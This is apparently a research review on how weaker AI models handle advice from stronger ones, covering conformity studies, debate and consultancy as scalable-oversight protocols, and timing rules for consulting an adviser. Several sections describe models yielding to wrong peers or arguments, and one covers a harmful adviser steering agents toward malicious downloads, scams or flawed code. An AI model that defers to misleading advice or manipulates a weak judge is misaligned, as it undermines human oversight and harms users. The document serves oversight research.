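A supervisor helps most when the weaker model often accepts its good corrections and seldom accepts its bad ones. In the earlier example of 100 disagreements, a model that switched equally often whether its partner was right or wrong gained 24 answers from the better partner and lost 12 with the worse one. With the same partners, a model that accepted 80% of good corrections and 20% of bad ones would gain answers from both. It would gain 50 from the better partner, which is right in 70 disagreements (56 corrected, 6 made wrong), and 20 from the worse one, which is right in 40 (32 corrected, 12 made wrong).

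### When the source gives only an answer

A bare answer gives the weaker model no reasons to examine. Qu and colleagues studied this case with four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 2,500 multiple-choice questions. The models saw answers from six simulated peers. The peers all gave the right answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or were mixed, with three giving the right answer and three each giving a different wrong one.

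Harmful revision rose from 15.6% with mixed peers to 62.9% with all-wrong peers, while beneficial revision rose only from 32.7% with mixed peers to 51.5% with all-correct peers. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct, but the comparison is uneven because the mixed condition already has three votes for the right answer. The all-correct condition adds only three more, while the all-wrong condition removes those three and puts six votes behind one wrong answer. Beneficial revision is also measured on questions the model first got wrong, which are probably harder.

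A fairer comparison uses only the questions that a model first got wrong. On those, the models adopted a unanimous right answer about 52% of the time and a unanimous wrong answer about 57% of the time. They were no more likely to adopt an answer when it was right, which is stronger evidence than the headline comparison that they are poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

When their peers were unanimous, neither Qwen2.5 7B nor Gemma 2 9B was selective about which answers it changed. Qwen gave up 95.5% of its right answers and corrected 98.2% of its wrong ones, so its accuracy depended almost entirely on the peers. Gemma mostly kept its own answers, giving up 18.4% of its right ones and correcting 5.0% of its wrong ones.

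Qu and colleagues also tried two common remedies. Step-by-step reasoning in both rounds cut harmful revision from 63.9% to 36.5% when all peers were wrong, but it also reduced beneficial revision. Both probably fell because the model's argument for its first answer stayed in the conversation and supported that answer whether it was right or wrong. They also tried reflection, asking the model to reconsider after its second answer. Harmful revision fell from 63.9% to 41.2% and beneficial revision from 52.7% to 33.4%, mainly because models went back to their first answers. Both rates fell by just over a third, so reflection would shrink a supervisor's effect without changing whether that effect was good or bad.

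The peers in this experiment were scripts, not stronger models. The results apply most directly to a supervisor that gives a verdict without an explanation.

### What reasons add

If a supervisor explains its corrections, a weaker model could accept those with sound reasons and reject the rest. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, tested whether reasons have this effect among five copies of GPT-4o. The copies disagreed on 1,040 exam questions, and each copy answered these again in three separate conditions: seeing nothing from the others, seeing only their answers, and seeing their answers with reasoning. In the first condition, the copies changed their answers in 37% of 5,200 cases.

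In 487 cases, a copy kept its answer when it reconsidered alone and when it saw only the others' answers, but switched to a peer's answer after reading the reasoning. Of these changes, 146 went from wrong to right, 166 from right to wrong and 175 from one wrong answer to another. More changes were harmful than beneficial, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

These counts understate the copies' judgment, because a copy can adopt the right answer only if a peer has it. Among copies that began with a wrong answer and kept it when reconsidering alone, about half had no peer with the right answer. Hao and colleagues therefore compared only cases in which a correction was possible, and adjusted for how many peers shared the copy's first answer. When copies saw only their peers' answers, they adopted right answers 33% of the time and wrong ones 24% of the time. When they also saw the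 reasoning, the rates were 40% and 32%. The GPT-4o copies were somewhat selective in both conditions, but seeing the reasoning raised both rates by 7 to 8 points, so they adopted peers' answers more often without becoming more selective.

In another experiment, Hao and colleagues varied what accompanied a single peer's wrong answer. The table shows how often each model adopted that answer, in percent.

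| What came with the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| A claim that it is correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| Generic text that does not address the question | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| A plausible but wrong argument about the question | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

GPT-4o's rates are far higher than they would be in an ordinary debate, because Hao and colleagues chose questions on which it seemed likely to give up a right answer. That choice also makes ranking the three models unfair. Comparisons within each column are more informative. A specific wrong argument persuaded every model more than generic text did. Generic text raised GPT-4o's rate and lowered DeepSeek's. The specific arguments were also about 100 tokens longer, which may explain part of their effect.

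The five debating copies were equally capable, but the specific wrong arguments in the second experiment came from GPT-5.4, a much newer and stronger model than GPT-4o. Those arguments are closer to advice from a mistaken supervisor, except that GPT-5.4 was told which answer to argue for.

True explanations can help a model more than false ones harm it. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), a model saw its own earlier answer and a note about it. On questions where advice could change the result, a correct note led the model to fix 71.4% of its wrong answers when the note included a true explanation and 23.3% without one. A wrong note led it to change 20.5% of its right answers to wrong ones when the note included a false explanation and 1.9% without one. At these rates, asking for explanations does more good than harm if the supervisor is right in more than about 28% of its disagreements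 with the model, which most stronger supervisors should manage.

A weaker model may accept false reasons because models are poor at noticing that an argument is incomplete. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, asked models with 2 to 26 billion parameters whether an answer followed from a worked solution. The models approved 78% to 99% of solutions that lacked a required step.

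### The trade-off between resistance and receptivity

Developers can instruct a model to be more independent, but this may also make it reject good corrections. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) measured both effects in 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each model first answered alone. Four simulated peers then agreed on a wrong answer to each question the model had got right, and on the right answer to each question it had got wrong. The model's *resistance* is the share of its right answers that it kept, and its *receptivity* is the share of its wrong answers that it changed to the right one. In terms of the revision formula, resistance is 1 − *d* and receptivity is *r*.

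Hussain and Nielbo tested five methods that require an immediate answer, including a version of reflection. They plotted average resistance against average receptivity with each method and with no method, then fitted a straight line to the six points. The line sloped downwards on all three benchmarks (MMLU, GPQA and SimpleQA) and explained 80% to 90% of the variation in resistance. Six points are few, but the slope was also negative for at least 22 of the 23 individual models.

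Moving along the line means gaining resistance but losing receptivity. Reflection raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. Hussain and Nielbo wrote another instruction specifically to avoid this trade-off, telling the model to decide on the merits and to change its answer only for a reason it could name. With that instruction, resistance rose by 4.9 points, but receptivity still fell by 10.7.

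Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the source is right. Without any method, the models kept 74.9% of their right MMLU answers and accepted 59.6% of the corrections. At these rates, if the source is right in 80 of 100 disagreements and the model in the other 20, the model makes a net gain of about 43 correct answers, compared with about 32 with reflection. Reflection does better than no method only if the source is right in fewer than about a third of the disagreements. By the same calculation, none of the five methods would do better than no method on MMLU or GPQA with a source that is right at least half the time. A method that protects a model from misleading peers would therefore usually reduce what the model gains from a stronger supervisor.

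Showing a model its earlier answer also weakens the effect of both good and bad corrections. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, a bare wrong note spoiled 27.6% of right answers when the earlier answer was hidden and 1.9% when it was shown. But showing the earlier answer also lowered the correction rate from a bare correct note by 40 percentage points, after adjusting for changes the model made without advice.

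Some of Hussain and Nielbo's results count against the idea that weaker models respond mainly to confidence. When peers who were wrong claimed to be certain, the models adopted their answer on 18.6% of MMLU questions, compared with 22.8% when the peers simply stated it. A one-line reason raised the rate to 24.9%. Models that scored higher on MMLU were less likely to follow the wrong group, but the number of active parameters made no difference.

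The peers were again scripts with no greater ability than the models, and four of them gave the same answer. The exact rates are therefore weak evidence about how a model would respond to one stronger advisor. The trade-off is more likely to apply to a stronger supervisor, because a general instruction to be firm applies equally to good and bad corrections.

### What a better remedy would need

A remedy that avoided the tradeoff between resisting bad corrections and accepting good ones would increase resistance without reducing acceptance, or increase both. Since a wrong answer and a right one can be presented in the same words, such a remedy has to bring in evidence about which is correct.

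Hussain and Nielbo's sixth method improved both resistance and receptivity on some questions. They prompted the model to work through each question step by step after reading its peers' answers and before giving its own. On 20 MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and the physical sciences, resistance rose from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%. Neither changed clearly on the 37 subjects that mainly require recall. On GPQA and SimpleQA, the method raised one measure but lowered the other, as the instructions did. SimpleQA answers can't be worked out by reasoning, and these models rarely worked out GPQA answers correctly.

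Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after seeing the differences between the benchmarks, so a new set of questions would be a better test. But a rater who knew only the criterion agreed with them on 56 of the 57 subjects, so the division was not arbitrary.

The gain in receptivity seems to conflict with Qu and colleagues' finding that step-by-step reasoning suppressed good corrections. Qu and colleagues' models also reasoned before reading their peers' responses, so they could then continue a faulty argument. Hussain and Nielbo's models gave their first answers without reasoning, so they had no earlier argument to continue. This difference may explain the apparent conflict, but the studies also used different models and questions.

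Models also accept wrong corrections more often when refuting them takes more checking. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) pressured eight models, with their reasoning mode turned off, to accept wrong answers to logic puzzles. The models adopted the wrong answer 6.4% of the time when one clue was enough to refute it and 48.0% of the time when refuting it took 12 or 16 clues. Every model gave in more often on the harder question, even when both questions came from the same puzzle. The experiment used only wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show whether easier checking also helped the models accept good corrections.

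Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking up facts or using a tool would help when a model can't derive the answer, but they didn't test this. A coding agent can already check its work this way by running tests, but only for the faults the tests cover.

A source's track record is another kind of outside evidence. Batra and colleagues described a peer to the receiving model as a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong or poor record on similar questions. For Qwen3.5 9B, changing the record shifted the model's preference about 7 times as much as changing the status. The ratio was 80 for Llama 3.1 8B and 2.4 for Gemma 4 E4B. An accurate record could help a weaker model decide which supervisor to follow, but it would not help the model identify the occasional bad correction from a supervisor that is usually right.

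### A helpful adviser and a harmful one

Models may have enough information to reject bad advice and still follow it. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on three kinds of task. The models had to find a safe download among websites that included malicious ones, choose the best listing while avoiding a scam, or pick the one code change that fixed a security flaw.

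GPT-5 was the adviser throughout. It is older than the models it advised, but Robinson and colleagues gave it the correct solution, so it was better informed than the agents, though not more capable. It recommended the right action in one condition and steered the agent away from that action in the other.

Without advice, the agents solved about 71% of the tasks. Helpful advice raised this to 91%, while harmful advice lowered it to about 31%. The loss was smallest in the coding task (26 points), where agents could inspect the proposed changes, and largest in web navigation (50 points), where they couldn't see where the next link led. With only 24 tasks, the averages are more reliable than the results for any one model.

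Robinson and colleagues then asked the agents to rate the advised action from −1 (harmful to the goal) to 1 (best possible). The agents rated helpful advice 0.54 on average and harmful advice −0.47. The researchers conclude that the agents could evaluate advice but didn't use that ability because they trusted the adviser too readily. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) is consistent with this, since models often adopted a candidate answer that they correctly rejected when asked to check it. However, the agents' ratings are averages, so they may have rated most harmful advice correctly and still misjudged the particular advice that misled them.

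Two remedies recovered some of the loss. A warning that the advice could be helpful or manipulative recovered 18 of the 41 points lost to harmful advice, but removed 16 of the 20 points gained from helpful advice. The other remedy, a "vigilance harness", separates the model's judgment from the adviser's words. One query extracts the advised action, a second has the model rate that action without seeing the advice, and a third has the model choose an action on its own. A program then updates its estimate, from 0 to 1, of how useful the adviser is. If the advised action differs from the model's own choice, the program follows the advice only when this estimate exceeds the model's estimated success rate without advice.

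The harness recovered 36 of the 41 points lost to harmful advice and removed 17 of the 20 gained from helpful advice. Agents using the harness scored about 4 points below their solo baseline with a harmful adviser and 3 points above it with a helpful one. Robinson and colleagues say the harness keeps most of the benefit of good advice, but these averages are close to what the agents would have scored by ignoring the adviser.

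The harness's formula explains much of this. The estimate of usefulness starts at 0.5, and one positive rating *v* raises it to 0.5 + 0.25*v*². For an agent that succeeds 70% of the time on its own, advice on a single decision prevails only if its rating exceeds 0.89. The average rating of helpful advice raises the estimate to only 0.57.

Starting with more trust doesn't solve the problem, because the harness would then follow harmful advice as well as helpful advice. If the estimate begins at 0.9, one average rating moves it to 0.92 for helpful advice and 0.87 for harmful advice, both above the 0.7 threshold. Accepting advice whenever its rating is positive would make more direct use of the agents' ability to tell the two apart.

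The right amount of caution also depends on how well the weaker model does alone. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, a wrong answer close to the right one reduced the model's success rate from 76% to 22% on questions it usually solved alone. On questions it almost never solved, a similar wrong answer raised the rate from 0.4% to 15.6%, so a flawed correction can help when the model would otherwise almost certainly fail.

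### What happens when a model yields

If reading advice settles a model's choice, asking for an explanation afterwards may be too late. Batra and colleagues tested this by interrupting models before they wrote any reasoning and forcing an answer. When Qwen3.5 9B changed its answer in debate, the forced answer matched its final one 65.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% when it reconsidered alone. The other two models showed smaller but clear differences. The reasoning a model writes after reading its peers' responses may therefore often justify a choice it has already made.

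The peers' arguments still influenced Qwen. When Batra and colleagues showed it either the peers' answers alone or their reasoning alone, the reasoning shifted its preference more than twice as much as the answers did.

Debate raised the group's accuracy over an initial majority vote by only about one point in two of the models, with no clear gain in the third. The share of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer was 3.1 to 7.4 points higher than in the solo control. All the debaters were copies of one model, so the small gain is weak evidence of what a stronger supervisor could add. The finding about early choices is more relevant because it concerns how a model responds to a message before it writes its own reasoning.

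A model may also keep its original line of thought after changing its answer. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested this using questions with an unstated intermediate fact. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, for example, a model first has to identify Spain. Three scripted peers then gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, without mentioning any country. As the model began its second answer, Ni and Zou decoded its internal activity to see whether the original intermediate fact was still present.

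In three of the four models, the fact remained detectable when the model gave in. On a scale where 0 means the fact was no more detectable than an unrelated one, the score was 0.85 for Qwen3.5 4B, 0.22 for Qwen3.6 27B and 0.24 for Gemma 4 E4B. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.03, but this rose to 0.25 when Ni and Zou hid the model's first answer, so the fact was not detectable merely because the model had stated it earlier.

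Artificially strengthening the original premise sometimes brought back the original answer. At the most effective setting, it did so in 41% of trials with Qwen3.5 4B, compared with 8% for an unrelated premise. The effect was weaker in Qwen3.6 27B and absent in Gemma and Llama. Ni and Zou stress that detecting a premise in a model does not prove that the model believes it.

No stronger model took part, so the experiment can't show whether a supervisor's better arguments would replace the original premise more completely. These internal traces also don't offer an easy way to identify good corrections. When copies of each model debated freely, Ni and Zou compared a vote based on the traces with a vote on the stated answers. After the first exchange, the trace-based vote was no more accurate for any of the four models. For Qwen3.5 4B, it was right 71% of the time, while the vote on stated answers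 was right 76% of the time.

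## What happens when a weaker judge relies on a stronger model

In scalable oversight experiments, a weaker judge reads a stronger model's arguments and decides which answer is right. Like an executor reading advice, it has to choose even though it can't fully check the reasoning. Comparing its accuracy with and without the arguments shows whether they made it more accurate or only persuaded it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position.

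### Direct answering, consultancy and debate

These experiments usually give the judge a question with two possible answers. The judge chooses without help in the baseline condition, called *direct answering*.

In *consultancy*, a stronger model argues for one answer over several rounds, and the judge can ask it questions. The experimenters assign the model its answer, which is wrong half the time.

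In *debate*, two copies of the stronger model defend opposite answers. In each round, both usually write at the same time after reading the previous rounds, so each can attack the other's earlier claims. The judge reads the whole exchange before choosing an answer. These debaters can't change sides, unlike the models in earlier experiments that debated and then answered for themselves.

Consultancy invites deference because the judge hears only one side and may depend on the consultant for the evidence against it. Let *p* be how often the judge accepts the consultant's answer when it is right, and *q* how often the judge accepts it when it is wrong. Then:

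accuracy under consultancy = ½*p* + ½(1 − *q*) = 50% + (*p* − *q*)/2

If a consultant argues for the right answer to two-choice questions half the time, a judge that accepts 90% of its answers, whether right or wrong, scores exactly 50%. The judge's accuracy doesn't change if the consultant becomes equally more persuasive for right and wrong answers.

Debate should counter this because the two sides are equally skilled, so polished writing favors neither. Any remaining advantage should come from arguing for the truth. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018, expected such an advantage because they thought lying convincingly was harder than refuting a lie.

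### Judges who could not read the story

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. The debaters and consultants, which ran on GPT-4 Turbo, had the full text and could quote from it. A program marked each quotation that matched the story. The table gives the judges' accuracy in percent.

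| Protocol | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering, without the story | 48 | 60 |
| Consultancy | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate recovered about 60% of the gap between judging without the story and judging with it. Consultancy recovered little. By the formula above, a score of 54% means the model judge accepted the consultant's right answers only 8 percentage points more often than its wrong ones. For the human judges, the difference was 56 points.

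Khan and colleagues also made the debaters and consultants more persuasive, mainly by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made the judge more accurate in debates, where an equally skilled opponent argued the other side, but less accurate when a consultant argued alone.

However, the debaters were stronger mainly because they had the story. When Khan and colleagues had Claude 2 judge debates between GPT-4 models on exam questions, with no hidden text, Claude 2 did no better than when it answered the questions directly. In the story task, quotations seem to have helped judges more than arguments did. Judges were most accurate when debaters could submit only quotations, and less so when they could add arguments, which made the wrong answer easier to defend.

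The human judges' mistakes also suggest that lack of evidence was a bigger problem than blind trust. In 74% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. This resembles the informed oversight problem, in which the overseer lacks information that the model has. The judge trusted the consultant without plausible evidence in only 14% of these consultancies. In debates, wrong verdicts most often occurred because the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations.

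### Judges who could see everything

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) tested whether debate still helps when the judge lacks ability rather than information. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In three of the nine tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge had the same information as the debaters.

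Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but debate's advantage over direct answering was less consistent. When the article was hidden, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, although all of them did better still when they could read the article.

On text questions with nothing hidden from the judge, GPT-3.5 improved slightly with debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change. Gemma 7B did worse, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma was too weak to learn much from the debates. If so, debate helps a judge that is weaker than the debaters but can still follow them, though four judges are too few to establish this.

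Judges also sometimes failed to use good arguments. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 logic-puzzle debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, as the judge, had chosen the wrong side. In 11 of them, it made a logical error, often after the debater with the right answer had identified the flaw in its opponent's case. Asking judges to reason step by step made no difference or lowered their accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weaker judges then relied on their own reasoning over the debaters' better reasoning, which would fit the view that weaker models defer too little.

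Few real advisers are wrong half the time, so Kenton and colleagues also studied *open consultancy*, in which the consultant argues for the answer it chooses. As the consultant, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right answer on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the questions with images. Judges found it equally convincing whether it was right or wrong.

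A judge's accuracy then depends mainly on how often the consultant is right. The judge that accepts 90% of answers and scores 50% in ordinary consultancy would score about 77% with a more reliable consultant that is right 84% of the time, even though its own judgment is no better.

In *open debate*, an opponent argues against the stronger model's chosen answer. Judges caught many more of the stronger model's mistakes this way, but they also rejected more of its right answers. Instructing judges to be more independent involves much the same trade-off. On tasks with a hidden article, judges were less accurate overall in open debate than in open consultancy. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well either way, and the weaker judges were less accurate with open debate.

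### Debate with newer models

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and consultant in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, and the judges could see everything the debaters could. Each judge chose between two statements before reading a debate and again afterwards. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the human judges and several of the model judges.

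| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Consultancy did not help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, and it lowered Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%.

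The title's contrast between people and models is somewhat misleading because the two groups started from such different scores. The people began below 50%, while all the models had more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. Even after the debate, the people were less accurate than any of the models in the table had been before it. The differences among the models are more informative. Gemma, by far the weakest, lost 25 points, while the only model with a clear gain was much closer to the debaters in ability. This fits Kenton and colleagues' suggestion that some judges are too weak to benefit from debate.

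Debate can also strengthen a belief the judge already has, because each side gives it reasons to keep that belief. Carro and colleagues instructed Sonnet 4 to hold either a correct or a mistaken general belief about each topic. After debate, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the correct belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the mistaken one. A consultant had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% with the correct belief and raising it from 11% to 21% with the mistaken one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, improved from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate when it held a mistaken belief. All these judges were instructed to hold the belief, so any that kept it may have done so partly because they were following instructions.

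A weaker judge may also be worse at telling good consultants from bad ones. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 7B judged claims about Covid-19 and climate change. Both became more accurate when the consultant was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. GPT-4o did better with a stronger consultant than with a weaker one, but weak and strong consultants swayed Qwen equally. Debate made both judges, especially Qwen, less vulnerable to wrong arguments.

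### A critic that can agree

Debaters in most of these experiments have to defend an assigned answer, even a wrong one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed that requirement in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it, and another copy of the same model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The baseline, open consultancy, used the same proposer but no critic.

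The table shows how the critic changed the judge's score. The score gives equal weight to accuracy on right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last two columns show how often the judge checked the solution for itself in the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Solo scores (%) | Change with critic (points) | Judge checks, no critic (%) | Judge checks, critic (%) |
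|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | Programming | 73.7, 65.2 | +7.3 to +14.0 | 99 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | 62.5, 12.5 | +14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | 60.5, 28.8 | +15.7 | 100 | 100 |
| gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | Programming | 67.7, 59.0 | +1.4 | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | Programming | 65.2, 52.0 | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |

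The critic clearly helped the first three judges, mainly by making them approve fewer wrong solutions. It had no clear effect on the other two. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the unaided judge at recognizing correct solutions and when the judge kept checking the solution for itself. The judges that did not benefit checked much less often once they had the critic's opinion. The size of the ability gap does not explain the difference, since the judge with the largest gap and one of those with the smallest gaps both improved.

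Both conditions held in three pairs and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether both are necessary. The pairs that benefited also included the most capable models. The gain does not seem to come from extra computation alone, since adding a second consultant on the programming tasks did not close the gap between consultancy and debate. Removing the later rounds made no difference, so a single independent critique was enough.

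In the pairs that benefited, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's. A judge that adopted the critic's verdict every time would have done about as well. The experiment therefore shows that a weaker judge can benefit from a stronger critic, but not that the two together perform much better than the critic alone.

### People who checked a model's answers

Human judges also have trouble telling true arguments from false ones. According to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models arguing for true and false claims were equally persuasive when people had little confidence in their own answers. False arguments were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident in the truth. But 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so confidence was a poor guide to who needed persuading.

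Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, found that people who chatted with an unreliable model scored higher than either the model alone or people working without it. The researchers suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model helped.

Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that, on exam questions, conversations that ended in a right answer were shorter than those that ended in a wrong one. People were most accurate when they didn't talk to the model. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the results are also consistent with people giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's.

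A person who answers the questions they know and accepts a model's answers to the rest can outscore both the model and their own unaided work, without any skill at evaluating arguments. Suppose the person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-choice questions and guesses the rest, scoring about 55. The model correctly answers 28 of those 40 and 42 of the other 60, scoring 70. Together they score 82, from the person's 40 correct answers and the model's 42. If the model also knew the 40 answers, the pair would score no higher than the model alone.

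Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether simple forms of help made people better at evaluating a model's answers. In the preliminary experiment, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5 Turbo about hard two-choice questions, and half of them also read arguments that a model had written for each answer. The model alone scored 75%, compared with 69% for people who only chatted with it and 73% for those who also read both arguments. In the longer version of their paper, they report that reading both arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

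In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each received 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. They first stated how likely they thought each answer was. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

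The list did not help. Participants who received it scored 73%, those who did not scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 75%. Among the participants recruited first, those with the list did slightly worse, but the later group showed no such difference. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the lists' suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Doing research made participants in both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers, even wrong ones, although their confidence rose more when the answers were right. Some said they had found nothing that contradicted the model. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports an existing belief.

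Some increase in confidence would be reasonable even without bias. Suppose research exposes a fifth of a model's wrong answers and never seems to contradict a right one. If the model is right 75% of the time, finding no contradiction should raise a person's confidence from 75% to 79%, even when the answer is wrong. Every participant saw GPT-4's answer before starting research. A comparison group that researched the questions without seeing it would help show how much of the misplaced confidence came from the answer and how much from the difficulty of the questions.

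### Deference as the result to beat

Recchia and colleagues propose open consultancy as a baseline, so that an oversight method has to beat simple deference to the stronger model. They knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model as the consultant in which a method had beaten open consultancy. Elasky and colleagues' critic beat it in three of five pairs, but their judges were models.

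Debate often looks less impressive by this standard. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, a judge scored 76% after reading a debate, but GPT-4 Turbo answered 92.5% of the questions correctly when it could read the story, so the judge would have done better by accepting such a model's direct answers. The people in Carro and colleagues' experiment scored 57.6% after debate, but would have scored at least 84% by accepting the unaided answers of any of the five commercial models tested.

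That comparison assumes that the stronger model honestly gives its best answer. Debate is designed for cases where the judge can't rely on this, because the judge hears arguments for both answers, whichever one the stronger model prefers. If debate is 76% accurate, as in Khan and colleagues' study, it would be better than deferring to the stronger model only if that model's own answers were right less often than that.

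Always deferring to the stronger model also fails when the judge's verdicts are used to train that model. A judge that approves every answer rewards right and wrong ones equally, so training on its verdicts doesn't favor the right ones. A judge that catches some of the stronger model's mistakes can therefore be more useful for training than one that always defers, even if it is less accurate overall.

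## Whether the timing and amount of advice decide its effect

In most experiments so far, researchers fixed in advance when the weaker model would receive advice. An agent repairing software may take dozens of steps, and advice could help at some and do nothing at others. At the start, the advisor has little information beyond the task description. Later, it can use the results of failed attempts, but its advice may interrupt work that was going well. At the end, it can review a finished solution, but this helps only if the weaker model still makes changes.

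Sowietzki and colleagues tested timing by keeping the same executor (Gemini 3 Flash) and advisor (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and changing the rule for when to consult. One rule was ARIA, a small program that learns when a consultation is worth its price.

### How ARIA learns when to consult

The executor worked inside Magentic-One, a framework in which an orchestrating model gives instructions one at a time. The system could consult the advisor before each new instruction, when stalled progress forced a new plan, and just before submitting its answer. At each of these contact points, ARIA decided whether to consult the advisor. If consulted, the advisor read the task and the full record of the work, then recommended next steps. If the advisor judged a finished solution to be off track, the system allowed one more round of revision before submitting.

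ARIA itself sees only a short summary of the situation, with three parts:

- the position in the task: the first contact point, the second or third, any later one, or the last one before submission
- the latest output: none yet, output without an error, or an error
- whether the executor has already received advice on this task

These give 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible states. Output without an error may still be wrong, since a program can fix the wrong fault.

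When a training run ends, ARIA scores it:

return = success − *κ* × number of consultations

A run's return is 1 for success or 0 for failure, minus a penalty, *κ*, for each consultation. The researchers set *κ* to 0.10 times the average cost of one consultation, divided by the average cost per task of consulting at every contact point. On SWE-bench Verified, those costs were 4.9 and 16.6 cents, so *κ* is about 0.03. With three consultations, a successful run returns about 0.91 and a failed run about −0.09. Ignoring any effect on later consultations, a consultation raises the expected return if it increases the chance of success by more than about 3 percentage points.

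ARIA keeps two average returns for each state, one for staying silent and one for consulting. Each average covers the training runs in which ARIA made that choice in that state, and counts only the consultations from that point on. ARIA usually takes the option with the higher average, but it chooses at random some of the time (40% at first, falling to 10%) to keep collecting evidence about both. After about 150 training runs on about 50 software tasks, the researchers froze the averages and tested ARIA on new tasks.

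### The same advisor at different times

The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved, averaged over three runs. Every rule except the single plan allowed up to four consultations per task.

| When the system consulted the advisor | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (executor alone) | 18.0 | 21.3 | 72.5 |
| Once, for a plan at the start | 24.0 | 24.0 | 70.0 |
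| When the orchestrator chose to | 29.3 | 30.0 | 87.5 |
| At random | 28.0 | 30.7 | 85.8 |
| At every opportunity | 34.0 | 35.3 | 87.5 |
| By fixed rules (start, end and stalls) | 41.3 | 34.7 | 83.3 |
| When ARIA chose to | 48.0 | 34.7 | 93.3 |
| Advisor does the whole task | 62.0 | 51.3 | 98.3 |

On SWE-bench, ARIA recovered 68% of the performance gap, compared with 23% for random timing and 36% for consulting at every opportunity. ARIA used 2.8 consultations per task and random timing used 2.5, so the amount of advice can't explain most of the difference between them.

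Consulting at every opportunity probably did poorly because it used up its four consultations too soon. ARIA's SWE-bench runs averaged between five and six contact points, so a system that consulted at the first four would often have had no consultations left for the review before submission, where ARIA made 53.5% of its own. When the executor had clean output and no earlier advice, consulting at that review raised the success rate by an estimated 54 percentage points, with a plausible range of 15 to 85. This estimate relies on ARIA's random choices during training.

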